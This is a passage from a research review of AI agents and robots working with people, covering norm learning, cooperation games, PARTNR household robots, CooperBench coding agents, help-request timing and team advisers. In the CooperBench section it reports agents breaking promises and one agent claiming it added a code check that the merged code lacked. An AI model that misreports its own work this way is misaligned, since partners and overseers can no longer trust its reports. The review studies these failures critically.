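R = α R_interaction + (1 − α) R_knowledge.

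R_knowledge is high when the model is unsure of the answer. R_interaction estimates from earlier replies how likely people are to answer usefully. For comparison, the researchers ran two agents that each had only one of these rewards, and a baseline agent that was free to compose any sentence.

| Agent | Useful replies at the end | Recognition accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 33%, up from 22% | 39.4% |
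| Knowledge only | 12.3% | 31.4% |
| Interaction only | Highest of the four | Little benefit from the answers |
| Both rewards, free wording | 6%, when the researchers stopped it | Little benefit from the answers |

The agent with only the knowledge reward asked hard questions, such as whether a tool suited left-handed people, and fewer and fewer people replied. The agent with only the interaction reward kept asking easy questions about colours and times of day. The agent with both rewards gradually asked more about materials and less about reasons or the number of objects, which fits earlier research on what people like to answer online. When human editors reworded its questions, the response rate rose only to 37%.

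This was the only method that faced real strangers in a live setting. But a reply rate is a crude measure of a norm, because it counts an offended person's silence the same as a busy person's. The method also needs many attempts. The agent with both rewards made 236,000, which would take a hospital cart making 100 deliveries a day about six and a half years. A cart would have to know most of the ward's norms before its first shift and use people's reactions for small corrections.

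### When interests partly conflict

A picker paid by the item and a robot on a tight schedule may both benefit from entering an aisle first, but a jam would delay both. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) studied such situations with repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. Over 50 rounds, each player earns 150 points if both always cooperate and 50 if both always defect, but in any one round a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

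The researchers compared 25 algorithms. The most consistent, S++, chooses among ready-made strategies using an aspiration level α, roughly the payoff per round it considers achievable. It considers only strategies that could earn at least α. After following one for m rounds with average payoff R, it updates

α ← λᵐ α + (1 − λᵐ) R.

Suppose α starts at 4 and λᵐ is 0.8. Two spells at 1 point per round lower α to 3.4 and then to 2.92. A strategy designed to reach mutual cooperation, which is worth 3, now qualifies because 3 is above α.

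S++ soon cooperated with copies of itself, but with people it reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. The researchers then built S#, a version with a set of messages it could use to announce its plans, and the ability to take account of its partner's proposals. In a final study with 66 people, being able to send messages doubled the share of cooperative rounds, both between two people and between a person and S#. Pairs of S# cooperated even more often. Many people broke promises or abandoned cooperation that was going well, whereas S# usually did neither.

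S# therefore followed two useful norms, honesty and loyalty, but its designers had built them in. It also inherited a less attractive habit from S++, which starts by trying to get the larger share and keeps doing so with partners who tolerate it. On a ward, a cart that bargained this way for its own department would serve the least assertive staff last. The games involved two players with full information and a limited set of messages, so they omit most of the ways a hospital would respond to such a cart.

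A follow-up, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, reports that S# often fails to cooperate with people when it can't talk to them. Its user studies use a resource-sharing game with two fair solutions, one safe but wasteful and the other more efficient but riskier. The picker and the robot face a similar choice in the aisle. They could each stay out while the other is inside, which is slow but requires little trust. Or they could enter together and take turns at the passing places, which is faster but leaves either one stuck if the other doesn't give way.

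### Groups and hidden costs

An assistant may please its user by making more work for the user's colleagues. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant which patients are ready to go home, and it messages six nurses to find out. If this saves the doctor four minutes but takes each nurse one minute, the team loses two minutes overall. An assistant rewarded for the doctor's satisfaction would still be rewarded for this.

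In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies up to September 2026 of language-model assistants organised around one user that came to involve other people. They found 118 distinct cases of risk. One study of information gathering warned of the burden on colleagues, and its agents also failed to contact everyone they needed to. In other studies, group travel plans left out some members' wishes, and assistants followed an instruction from someone with less authority instead of one from someone with more.

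The people affected by an assistant don't always use it. Of the 123 roles that Chen and colleagues recorded, 23 belonged to people involved only indirectly, for instance because a microphone picked up their speech or a user's emails mentioned them. The family behind the curtain is also involved only indirectly. They can't correct the cart, and a method that learns from users' replies would get no replies from them.

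Researchers had built a response for only 32 of the 118 cases, had proposed but not built one for 70, and had recorded none for the other 16. The available responses include keeping a separate memory for each person and recording who may authorise what. Chen and colleagues found no demonstrated method for reliably turning several people's preferences into a plan that is workable and fair to all of them. One proposal is to show the group which preferences a plan left out and how the assistant settled conflicts.

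These counts can't show how often assistants cause problems, because the review included only studies that identified a risk. Over half of the studies were preprints, and only seven of the cases came from healthcare. The review is more useful as a checklist. For the ward, it suggests measuring interruptions and extra work for everyone in the bay, as well as the time saved by the person who called the cart.

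### Copying bad norms

The main objection to learning from observed behaviour is that people's habits can be unfair. If staff routinely answer surgeons before nurses with equally urgent requests, a cart trained on recordings of them will learn to do the same. The log-likelihood term in Lerer and Peysakhovich's objective rewards any recorded action, good or bad. In their hunting game, observations led the agent to a better convention than it would have found alone, but observations could also lead an agent to a worse one. Abramson and colleagues warn that unchecked recordings of free play might be full of undesirable biases. None of these experiments was designed to test whether an agent picks up an unfair norm, so they don't show how strong the effect would be.

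A social learner doesn't have to copy everything, though. Ndousse and colleagues' agents follow others only when doing so increases their reward, and can learn to avoid copying poor performers. When they trained with imperfect experts, they still did better than agents that trained alone, although only one run in five surpassed those experts. Selective copying protects against incompetence more than unfairness. The cart may lose no points by ignoring an agency nurse, in which case it has no incentive to stop. The colours in the grid game also reflected real success, whereas rank in a hospital may not.

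A second reply is to have people control the training data or review the agent's output. Abramson and colleagues used prompts to steer the recorded play and asked participants to watch for ethical concerns. Krishna and colleagues had crowd workers approve every question before their Instagram agent posted it. Prior approval is practical for a comment on a photograph, but not for a cart that has to decide quickly at a doorway. Reviewers also catch rude actions more easily than missing ones. The Instagram agent received its photographs at random, so it could choose what to ask but not whom. A workplace agent that chose whom to ask might learn to skip people who seldom reply, and a reviewer who saw only its questions would not notice the omission.

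Having agents ignore local norms doesn't solve the problem either, because they still impose norms that the people affected had no part in making. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents, for example, imposed their own direction of travel.

It therefore makes sense to treat harmless conventions differently from norms that decide who gets served. The cart can learn which side of the corridor to use from a few observations. The hospital should decide openly whose request comes first, write that into the reward or into fixed rules, and let the cart use observations only to choose among the remaining options. The hospital can then compare how long surgeons, permanent nurses and agency nurses wait for equally urgent deliveries. It has to repeat the comparison every few months, because new staff will learn the ward's habits partly by watching the cart.

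## Language models as teammates

A supply cart that has learned one ward's habits can't help with a request its builder never planned for. A large language model might be able to, because it has learned about cups, kitchens and tidying up from text, and people can tell it what they want in ordinary words. So far, though, the evidence suggests that language models are better at doing a task alone than at working on it with someone else.

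### One instruction, step by step

A language model can't move a robot's arm, so builders let the model choose what to do next and leave the movement to separate controllers, often called skills. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) uses this design for a simulated four-legged robot that helps a person around the house. In one task, the pair has to bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them and take them to the dining table. The robot has no skill for filling a cup, so it needs the person to do that.

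1. The software describes the house to the model as text, listing the rooms, the furniture in each and the objects found so far. At the start, the list contains no cups.
2. The model reads the instruction, the list and a record of its own past actions. It then picks one action from a fixed menu: explore a room, go somewhere, open or close something, pick up, put down, wait, or declare the task done. Here it chooses to explore the living room.
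3. A controller drives the robot through the living room. The robot finds a cup, and the software adds it to the list.
4. The model reads the new list and chooses to pick up the cup. A few rounds later the cup is on the kitchen counter, and the robot waits for the person to fill it.

Some systems give the model camera images instead of a list, as one of the CHAIC helpers did.

Delay is the first problem, because the person keeps moving while the model computes. By the time the model has decided to fetch the second cup, the person may be carrying it. Each model in these tests made about 15 choices per task, so one extra second per choice adds about 15 seconds of idle time.

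The robot can also lose track of the state of the house. If it didn't see the person take the cup, its list still has the cup in the living room. Chang and colleagues' models also skipped steps, did them in the wrong order, or undid finished ones.

*Duplicated work* happens easily. For example, the person and the robot both notice that a cup is missing, and each goes to fetch one. The robot can't say that it is already on its way because its menu has no action for sending a message.

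### People alone, in pairs and with a robot

PARTNR contains 100,000 household tasks in 60 simulated houses. A language model wrote most of them, and the researchers estimate that about 83% of the automatically generated tasks are sound. People checked the 2,000 tasks set aside for validation and testing. In the human trials, 129 participants without special training controlled a character with a keyboard and mouse.

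| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Simulation steps | Robot's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people, one controlling the robot | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| A person and a robot guided by a large model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| A person and a robot guided by a small, specially trained model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

When a person controlled the robot, it did more than half the work and the pair needed 22% fewer steps than one person alone, so the robot's body wasn't the problem. When a language model controlled it, the robot still did some of the person's work, but the team took longer than one person alone. It needed 13% more steps with the small model and 40% more with the large one.

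The small model had learned from successful runs of the large one and answered 8.6 times faster. Chang and colleagues consider this speed important to its better results with people. The small model may have helped most with searching. Teams with it picked up their first object after 2,165 steps on average, compared with 2,459 for a person alone. If those averages cover the same tasks as the totals, these teams fell behind a person working alone only after the first pickup, when the partners had to divide up the objects.

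The high completion rates are weak evidence of the models' ability, because people repaired the robot's mistakes. When a language model also played the person, the large model's team completed 73% of tasks. The robot did about 60% of the work in those simulated teams, far more than with real people.

Simulated teams also allow a cleaner test of coordination. A single agent working alone needed 2,519 steps. Adding a second body reduced this to 2,298 when one model controlled both bodies and knew everything both had seen, but increased it to 3,295 when two copies of that model each controlled one body.

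Chang and colleagues contrast the 93% that people achieved with 30% for language models. The 30% comes from a harder condition, in which the robots had to recognise objects with their own cameras and use controllers that sometimes failed. With reliable controllers and perfect information about what the robots had seen, the models reached 73%. So 43 points of the 63-point gap appear only when perception and movement can go wrong, although a better planner would have recovered from more of those errors.

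### A retest with reasoning models

The models in PARTNR date from 2024. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) tested several others on its tasks, including o3-mini, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. When each robot had its own planner and the objects still had to be found, o3-mini had a success rate of 77%, against 73% for PARTNR's large model. But it took 4,977 steps instead of 3,295, and the higher success rate is not worth that delay if someone is waiting for the robots to finish.

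Even the four-point gain is doubtful. Li and colleagues define success as the share of individual decisions that worked, but they copied the 73% from the original paper, where it means the share of tasks completed. Their tests involved no people. Across the models, they saw robots try to pick up objects in other rooms, stand idle while the other robot worked, and declare tasks finished too early.

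These household results are too old to establish what a 2026 model could do in the same houses. Researchers have tested newer models on other tasks, which involve no robot and isolate one part of teamwork at a time.

### Deciding together from partial views

Suppose one agent knows which ingredients are in the kitchen and another knows what the guests like, and they have to agree on a menu. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, describe such problems as

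(s, O₁, …, Oₙ, D, R).

Here s is the true state, which no agent sees in full, and Oᵢ is the part that agent i sees. After talking, the agents choose one decision d from the set D, and all receive the reward R(s, d). Talking changes what the agents know but not s, so the problem is simpler than a game in which every move changes the world.

The researchers created 180 tasks and let the agents talk for up to six rounds. The best possible score is 100, and a plan that breaks a constraint, such as using more eggs than are available, scores zero. For comparison, a single agent received all the information at once and decided immediately.

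| Task | GPT-5.1, after talking | GPT-5.1, all information at once | GPT-4.1-mini, after talking | GPT-4.1-mini, all information at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu, with the facts as numbers | 96 | 97 | 12 | 95 |
| Menu, with tastes described in words | 56 | 91 | 28 | 85 |
| Sharing out jobs among three agents | 80 | 92 | 50 | 41 |

In the first row, the smaller model could plan a menu almost perfectly but couldn't do it through conversation. GPT-5.1 had trouble only when the information was less tidy. In the second row, pairs of GPT-5.1 models failed to produce a valid menu in 40% of tasks. When they did settle on a menu the kitchen could make, it usually matched the guests' tastes well, with an average score of about 93.

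Conversation can also improve decisions. GPT-4.1-mini assigned jobs better after talking, and Wang and colleagues suggest that discussion gives agents a chance to catch errors. They tested this by letting agents talk when every agent already had the full information. GPT-4.1-mini scored 55 after discussion and 41 when it decided immediately, while GLM-4.7 scored 80 after discussion and 59 when it decided immediately.

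The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning to compare them on equal terms, so the scores may understate what these models can do in normal use. Each agent also talked only to copies of itself.

### Guessing what a partner believes

An agent that misjudges what its partner has understood will explain too much or too little. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded what people believed while they worked together. In each of 25 pairs, a guide had a map showing a route and typed directions to a follower, who had to draw the route on a map without it. Afterwards, both reviewed their own actions, 2,987 in all, and recorded for each one why they had taken it, whether they thought their partner had understood, and how clear the team's goal was.

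Several models were then tested on predicting these answers. Choosing from six possible reasons, GPT-5.5 identified the follower's reason for acting about 60% of the time, but the guide's only about 30%. The most common reason, carrying out an agreed plan, accounts for about 42% of actions in the test sessions. Always guessing that reason might have been more accurate than GPT-5.5 for guides, but the published figure combines both roles, and the share for guides alone could be lower. A much smaller model, trained on the other sessions, reached 65% to 70% for followers but did no better than GPT-5.5 for guides.

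Knowing a partner's beliefs may also help less than expected. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the follower's own answers, its accuracy in predicting the type of the follower's next action rose by only two percentage points. Human pairs in which the guide could watch the drawing reported more agreement, but their routes were no more accurate than those of the other pairs (65% against 67%).

The session averages imply that the test set had only six sessions. People labelled many of their actions from memory, using screenshots and short recordings as reminders. All the partners were human, and someone who types directions to an agent may have quite different beliefs about what it has understood.

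### Two coding agents and one piece of software

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents working with other agents rather than with people. Each of the 652 tasks involves adding two features to the same software, and the two features usually require changes to the same code. In the paired condition, each agent received one feature and worked on its own copy of the code, but could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged the two versions and ran the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent wrote both features.

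Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent working alone. Letting the agents message each other reduced clashes between their edits but did not significantly change their success rate, although they spent up to 20% of their steps on messaging. In one case, two agents agreed who would edit which lines but never discussed which values their code should use, so their edits did not clash but the combined code failed.

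The researchers examined 50 failures by hand. In 42%, an agent had been told its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, and the remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a question unanswered. In a typical exchange from Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), one agent warned that their versions would conflict if its partner also added a certain section. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part.

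CooperBench (2026), a results page from May 2026, reports figures for the newer GPT-5.5. A single agent passed 56% of tasks, and two agents that could exchange code through Git, a standard tool for tracking changes, passed 51%. Two agents with a shared task list and notepad, one of them responsible for merging the work, passed 61%. Counting the 16 tasks missing from that last result as failures would lower it to 60%. In a smaller trial, removing the notepad reduced passes from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46.

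The organised pair took longer than one agent because the lead typically worked for another two minutes after its partner had finished. Both the model and the software had changed since the original study, so the page's results don't show why the gap was so much smaller. They do show that two agents don't have to do worse than one. The way the builder divides the work matters, as well as what the model can do.

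### Do the same abilities matter with people?

Khatua and colleagues theorise that agents need the same basic abilities to coordinate with people as with each other. For example, a cart must change its plan when a nurse says she has already fetched the airway kit, just as a programmer's partner must take account of code that somebody else is writing. The PARTNR results also fit the theory, since the robots slowed down both simulated partners and real people.

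This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A solo agent reads the descriptions of both features, while each member of a pair reads only one. Part of the gap therefore comes from having to pass information on, which would also hold back two human programmers. Khatua and colleagues say that human teams usually gain from extra members, but no human pairs attempted these tasks, so nobody knows how much their performance would drop.

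People also make up for a partner's failings, as they did in PARTNR. An agent that ignores warnings might complete nearly as many tasks with a patient person as a good teammate would, but the person would spend more time and be more frustrated. A person can also do things that a second coding agent in a separate workspace can't, such as watching the agent work or taking over its task.

The theory is most convincing when it predicts failure. An agent that breaks its promises to other agents will probably break them to people, but one that keeps them may still misread a tired nurse. Cross-play scores in Hanabi had the same limitation. A researcher could test the theory by ranking a dozen agents on how well they work with each other in pairs and on how well they work with people, then comparing the two rankings.

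### Compared with reinforcement learning

| | Language model with controllers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Pauses to compute before each choice | A small network can choose a move at every time step |
| Generality | Attempts thousands of differently worded tasks | Usually learns one game or one family of layouts |
| Explanation | Can give plans and reasons in words, which may be false | Gives none, unless the builder uses something readable such as a decision tree |
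| Data | Text that others have already collected, plus optional examples of the task | A simulator, a reward and often billions of practice steps |

Language models' advantage in explanation depends on whether the partner can verify what they say. One CooperBench agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later said it had, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the relevant code into their messages as evidence. Similarly, a household robot could send a picture of the cups it has filled.

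The table also leaves out how the agents were trained. The cooking agents that did best with people had trained with partners that were clumsy, stubborn or set in their ways. Language models learn mostly from text and from finishing tasks. Stanford HAI reports that the CooperBench researchers want training to reward coordination directly, which would bring the two approaches closer. The two approaches have been tested on different tasks, so the results so far don't show which makes the better teammate.

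### Hybrids

PARTNR's small model is one kind of hybrid. It keeps much of the large model's planning ability, completing 70% of tasks with a simulated partner compared with the large model's 73%, and its faster answers make it more useful to a person. But it needs training examples from similar tasks, so a builder would have to collect new ones for a hospital.

A language model can also leave parts of a problem to software that handles them better, as it does with the particle filter in the joystick-controlled arm described earlier. Wang and colleagues gave their agents a mathematical solver, which raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score for dividing up jobs from 53 to 81, but GPT-5.1's score fell from 80 to 76. The solver's last plan would have scored 97 on average, but GPT-5.1 never adopted it unchanged and usually tried to work out its own.

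It would be sensible to divide the supply cart's decisions by how quickly each has to be made. The language model would turn a request like "airway kit, bay 3" into a delivery and explain any delay to the nurse. A fast controller would steer and brake without waiting for the model, and fixed rules would prevent the cart from choosing a drug. If the model misunderstood a request, the cart could go to the wrong bay, but the mistake wouldn't cause a collision on the way.

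The controllers would have to report their failures clearly. In PARTNR, replacing perfect controllers with learned ones cut the share of tasks completed from 73% to 57%, partly because the model couldn't recover when the robot failed to grasp something. If a drawer on the cart jams, the controller has to report it to the model immediately, or the model will tell the nurse that the kit is ready.

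## When to speak, ask for help or give advice

Before sending a message, even a true one, an agent has to weigh how much it may help against the attention it takes. For example, if the supply cart announces a jammed drawer while a nurse is counting chest compressions, the nurse may lose count.

### The price of an interruption

Suppose a stuck robot could free itself in 60 seconds, or in 20 with a person's help, but helping would take the person away from other work for 30 seconds. Asking is better, because the robot and the person would lose 50 seconds in total instead of 60. If the interruption takes 45 seconds of the person's time, the total rises to 65, and the robot should carry on alone.

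In general, the robot should ask when

T_alone − T_help > w × I.

T_alone and T_help are the robot's recovery times without and with help, I is the time the person loses, and w is the value of the person's time relative to the robot's. The example assumes w = 1. During a resuscitation, a nurse's time might be worth twice the robot's, and then even the 30-second interruption would not be worthwhile.

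Help can also fail. If it works with probability q, and the robot has to spend the full 60 seconds afterwards when it doesn't, asking takes the robot 20 + 60(1 − q) seconds on average. With a 30-second interruption, asking is worthwhile only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%.

Sometimes the robot should wait before asking for help. Suppose it frees itself in 10 seconds half the time and needs 110 seconds the other half, which still averages 60. If it waits 10 seconds and asks only if it is still stuck, the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (10 + 20 + 30) = 35 seconds, compared with 50 for asking at once.

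### Speech or lights on a crash cart

The agent also has to choose how to deliver a message. Hospital staff lose time searching crash carts, the wheeled cabinets that hold drugs and equipment for resuscitation, partly because the layout differs between hospitals. Two studies from 2025 compared speech and blinking drawer lights on a robotic crash cart. Both were Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. Here the operator triggered every phrase and light from a tablet.

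*Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025) studied 84 people in a laboratory, in teams of three or four. Fewer than half had a clinical background, and most of those had six months' experience or less. Each team treated a manikin three times. In one round, a cart used speech to say where items were and lights to remind the team about medication. In another, it used lights for items and speech for reminders. In the third, it gave no help.

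People reported the lowest workload when the cart spoke locations and used lights for reminders, and they found this version the most useful and easiest to use. The version with light locations and spoken reminders came second, and the silent cart came last. Because the two versions differed in both channels, the study can't separate the benefit of spoken locations from that of light reminders.

In a pilot with 19 people, the cart's phrase "Kindly open drawer 1" took so long that people searched the drawers while waiting for it to finish. The researchers shortened it to "Drawer 1" and numbered the drawers. They also dropped alert sounds because people couldn't tell what the sounds meant.

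The second study took place at a two-day training event for medical staff. In *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*, Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025) observed 115 participants in teams of nine or ten as they tried to resuscitate a manikin of a one-year-old boy. Actors played his family, crying and interrupting with questions. Four teams had a cart that spoke, four had a cart with blinking lights and four had an ordinary cart. Two physician assistants operated the robotic carts, looking up each requested item in a catalogue before triggering the cart's response.

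Only 45 people completed the workload survey. They reported less effort with speech than with lights (p = .021) or the ordinary cart (p = .019), and less mental demand with speech than with lights (p = .042). The overall test across all workload measures was not significant (p = .086), so this is modest evidence. According to the abstract, speech also reduced mental demand compared with the ordinary cart, but the detailed results show no significant difference between those two. Frustration was somewhat higher with the robots, though not significantly, possibly because people asked for items that weren't in the cart and the operators had no phrase for telling them so.

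The 23 people who answered questions about robots at work rated the speech and light versions close to 3 out of 5 on average, with no clear preference for either.

Both studies favour speech for finding items, but neither reports whether it helped people find them faster. Lights only work if someone is near the cart and looking at it. Speech reaches everyone, which suits an urgent reminder but adds to the noise of a crowded room. Because people, rather than software, did the cart's listening and chose when it spoke, the results show how staff react to a competent cart but provide little evidence about whether software could be that competent.

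### Learning when to call for help

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained software to decide when a robot exploring tunnels should ask a distant operator for help. The operator can help by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. At every time step, the robot either continues alone or sends an alert.

The software looks at the recent history of the robot's speed, position, explored area and alerts, along with maps of nearby obstacles. A neural network compresses this into a summary, z, and uses it to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how useful an intervention would be. It also estimates the long-run value Q of each action a, continuing or alerting:

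Q(zₜ, aₜ) ≈ Σ γⁱ rₜ₊ᵢ + γⁿ max over a′ of Q(zₜ₊ₙ, a′), summed over i = 0, …, n − 1.

The first part adds up the discounted rewards r over the next n steps, and the second estimates everything after that. The robot takes the action with the higher value. The rewards are:

- +1 for a step in which the robot explores new ground, and −1 for a step in which it doesn't.
- 1 + 10 / (1 + e^−Δ) if an alert brings an intervention and the explored area then grows by Δ, or −1 if it doesn't grow.
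- −1 if nobody responds to an alert and the robot makes progress anyway, or +1 if it stays stuck, since the alert was then justified.

The network learned from 134 recorded missions in a simulator. It couldn't try out new alerts while learning from recordings, so the method lowers the network's estimates for choices that are rare in them.

An alert that leads to any progress earns more than 6 points, however busy the person was. The reward has no term for the person's time, and the robot doesn't observe what else the person is doing. In the notation of the stuck-robot example, the method learns about T_alone and T_help but not about I.

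Jiang and colleagues compared the full method with three simpler rules. The threshold rule sends an alert if the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds, or has explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The score rule uses the full method's two predictions, and sends an alert when the robot is expected to make little progress alone and expected helpfulness is high enough. LinUCB estimates the immediate reward of each choice and adds a bonus for uncertainty, but doesn't plan ahead. Simulated experts and novices, modelled on 27 real operators, answered every alert immediately.

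| Alert rule | Area with expert help | Area with novice help | Area per alert, expert | Area per alert, novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 199 m² | 190 m² | 8.3 m² | 4.7 m² |
| Score | 219 m² | 205 m² | 14.6 m² | 10.8 m² |
| LinUCB | 224 m² | 206 m² | 16.8 m² | 13.2 m² |
| Full method | 232 m² | 217 m² | 21.1 m² | 16.7 m² |

The full method explored 14% to 17% more than the threshold rule, but only 3% to 5% more than LinUCB. Most of the gain in area therefore came from taking the situation into account at all. The researchers also replayed 40 situations with and without help, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more when it had help. This check was necessary because the reward credits an intervention with all the progress that follows, including progress the robot would have made anyway.

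Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions while also checking the objects its cameras had detected.

| Measure | No alerts | Threshold rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
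| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned alerts, people explored significantly more and reported significantly less workload than in the other two sessions. Differences in trust and in how useful people found the alerts were not significant. The study didn't test the score rule or LinUCB, the methods that performed closest to the learned alerts in simulation, so it is good evidence against a crude threshold but doesn't establish that real operators need the full method.

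Workload was highest when the robot never interrupted anyone. Participants explained that alerts saved them from watching the robot constantly. The stuck-robot example leaves out the effort of checking on a robot that might not call. A reliable alert can save more attention than it takes because the person no longer has to keep checking.

### Advisers in a Minecraft rescue

A robot can ask for help when it detects that it is stuck, but an adviser has to judge whether other people are struggling and whether a comment would help them. DARPA, the US defence research agency, studied this problem in its Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) programme. Huang, Freeman and colleagues, in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3*, describe the advisers as agents that give or withhold advice to improve a team's motivation, coordination and score.

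Teams of three searched a partly collapsed building in Minecraft. A medic diagnosed victims, an engineer cleared rubble and a transporter moved victims quickly. Each team played two missions, with two minutes to plan and 15 to act. Six research groups built AI advisers, which sent text messages to one, two or all three players. Other teams had a human adviser or none.

Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, report that even teams with a human adviser did not do significantly better than teams with none. The 13 teams with the researchers' own AI adviser had the lowest scores, although they did best on a measure of collective effort. Those teams had tended to do worse on skill tests before the missions. The researchers' AI adviser sent the fewest messages and had a model of teamwork but not of the task.

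Pynadath and colleagues compare players' behaviour before and after each type of message, but don't report how often players did what a message asked. After the adviser pointed out that a player had ignored a teammate's requests, ignored requests became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. If each mission were equally likely to go either way, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing improvement in 12 or more. A more general reminder to help a teammate with many unmet requests was followed by improvement in only 2 of 20 missions. That may be weak evidence about the reminder's effect, because unmet requests can pile up during a mission whatever an adviser does.

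The content of the messages may matter more than their number. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, sorted the messages from all six AI advisers and compared them with scores in the second mission:

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as the location of a victim | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Mission status, such as the time left | 6.5% | 0.25 |
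| Encouragement | 30.2% | −0.24 |

These correlations don't show that encouragement lowered scores, because an adviser may encourage a team more when it is struggling, and teams that received more encouragement also received far more messages overall. One team got the message "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes, and the repetition may have done more harm than the encouragement itself.

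In a later analysis, *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) sorted 222 missions into eight groups based on the words teams spoke. The groups' average scores ranged from 421 to 635. Teams with each AI adviser differed significantly from teams with no adviser in how their conversation moved between these groups over time, but teams with the human adviser did not differ significantly from those with none.

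After messages from five of the six AI advisers, teams moved to a lower-scoring style of talk slightly more often than to a higher-scoring one. With the sixth, Pynadath and colleagues' adviser, teams moved up after 32.5% of messages and down after 20%. Those teams more often talked in low-scoring styles to begin with, so they had more room to move up.

Teams without an adviser talked in one of the three best styles in 16 of 28 missions, compared with 9 of 28 for teams with Pynadath and colleagues' adviser. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that stronger teams happened to end up without an adviser. But they measured the talk during the missions, when advice could already have affected it, so this comparison can't rule out that the advisers made teams worse. The skill tests taken before the missions are better evidence that the teams without an adviser were stronger from the start. Together,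 these evaluations don't establish that any adviser raised a team's score.

An adviser might do better by speaking only to teams that need advice. *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath, 2025) proposes checking a team after 10% of its mission. The adviser would speak only if the team's communications resembled those of low-scoring teams and its members' profiles also supported stepping in. It would check again at 30%, 50% and 70%, and repeat its advice only if the team hadn't improved.

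The program identified a mission's eventual group with 47% accuracy from the first tenth of the conversation and 76% accuracy from the first third. Nobody has tried the full procedure with live teams. The groups explained only about a fifth of the variation in scores, so an adviser that relied on them would sometimes interrupt a team that was doing well.

### Socratic, a coach for mismatched plans

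*Socratic* advises a team only when its members seem to be following different plans. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested it on two computer tasks. In Movers, two partners must work together to carry each of three heavy boxes to a truck. In Flood, a police car and a fire truck rescue seven victims at three sites. They can reach one of the sites only by repairing a bridge together. The partners often can't see each other and have no way to talk.

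To train the coach, 40 people played each task four times with a robot partner and marked which box or site they were heading for. Socratic used these recordings to learn how people with a given intention behave. During a new game, it infers each partner's intention from their actions. It then calculates g(x̂ | s), the score it expects from state s if they continue with their inferred intentions x̂, and g(x* | s), the score for the best shared plan x*. It intervenes when

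g(x* | s) − g(x̂ | s) > c + δ.

The left side is the possible gain from the advice. On the right, c is the penalty for interrupting and δ is a margin that guards against acting on small or mistaken differences. In Movers, where the player loses a point each time step, c was 1 and δ was 5, so Socratic intervened only if the estimated saving was more than six steps. In Flood, the researchers set c to 0 because they considered a short pause negligible compared with a rescue. When Socratic intervenes, the game stops and a suggestion appears. The player has to click to continue but may ignore the advice.

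In a randomised trial, 30 people played with the coach and 30 without, each with a robot partner. In Movers, coached teams averaged 90.8 points, compared with 78.6 for uncoached teams (p < .001), after the researchers subtracted a penalty for the interruptions. In Flood, coached teams rescued an average of 6.1 victims, compared with 5.3 for uncoached teams (p < .01). The coach intervened an average of 3.9 times in Movers and 2.3 times in Flood.

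This is much stronger evidence than the ASIST correlations, but it supports a narrower claim. Socratic could see the whole map, while the players saw only part of it and couldn't speak to each other. Some of the gain may have come from telling players what they couldn't see. A trial in which both groups could talk would show how much a coach adds to ordinary conversation. Each team also had only one person, so the experiment didn't test whether a coach can align two people's plans.

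### Finding bad messages in the logs

To find out which messages do harm, a builder has to record the messages, what people were doing at the time, what they did next and, if they consent, when they were speaking.

| Failure | What to look for in the log | Remedy tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| Late advice | People have already started the suggested action, or the chance to act has passed | Shorter phrases on the crash cart, not compared directly with the long ones; prediction of players' next actions in Socratic |
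| Repeated advice | The same message appears again although nothing in the task has changed | One message of each type per mission, in Pynadath and colleagues' adviser, without a test of the limit itself |
| Alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to frequent alerts | Responses become slower and rarer as alerts add up | Learned alerts, which cut the number by 37% in ten-minute sessions |
| Over-reliance | People follow wrong advice as readily as right advice, or stop checking the robot between alerts | None in these studies |
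| Blocked conversation | The robot speaks over someone, and a person then repeats an order or fails to confirm one | Lights for reminders, without a measure of interrupted speech |

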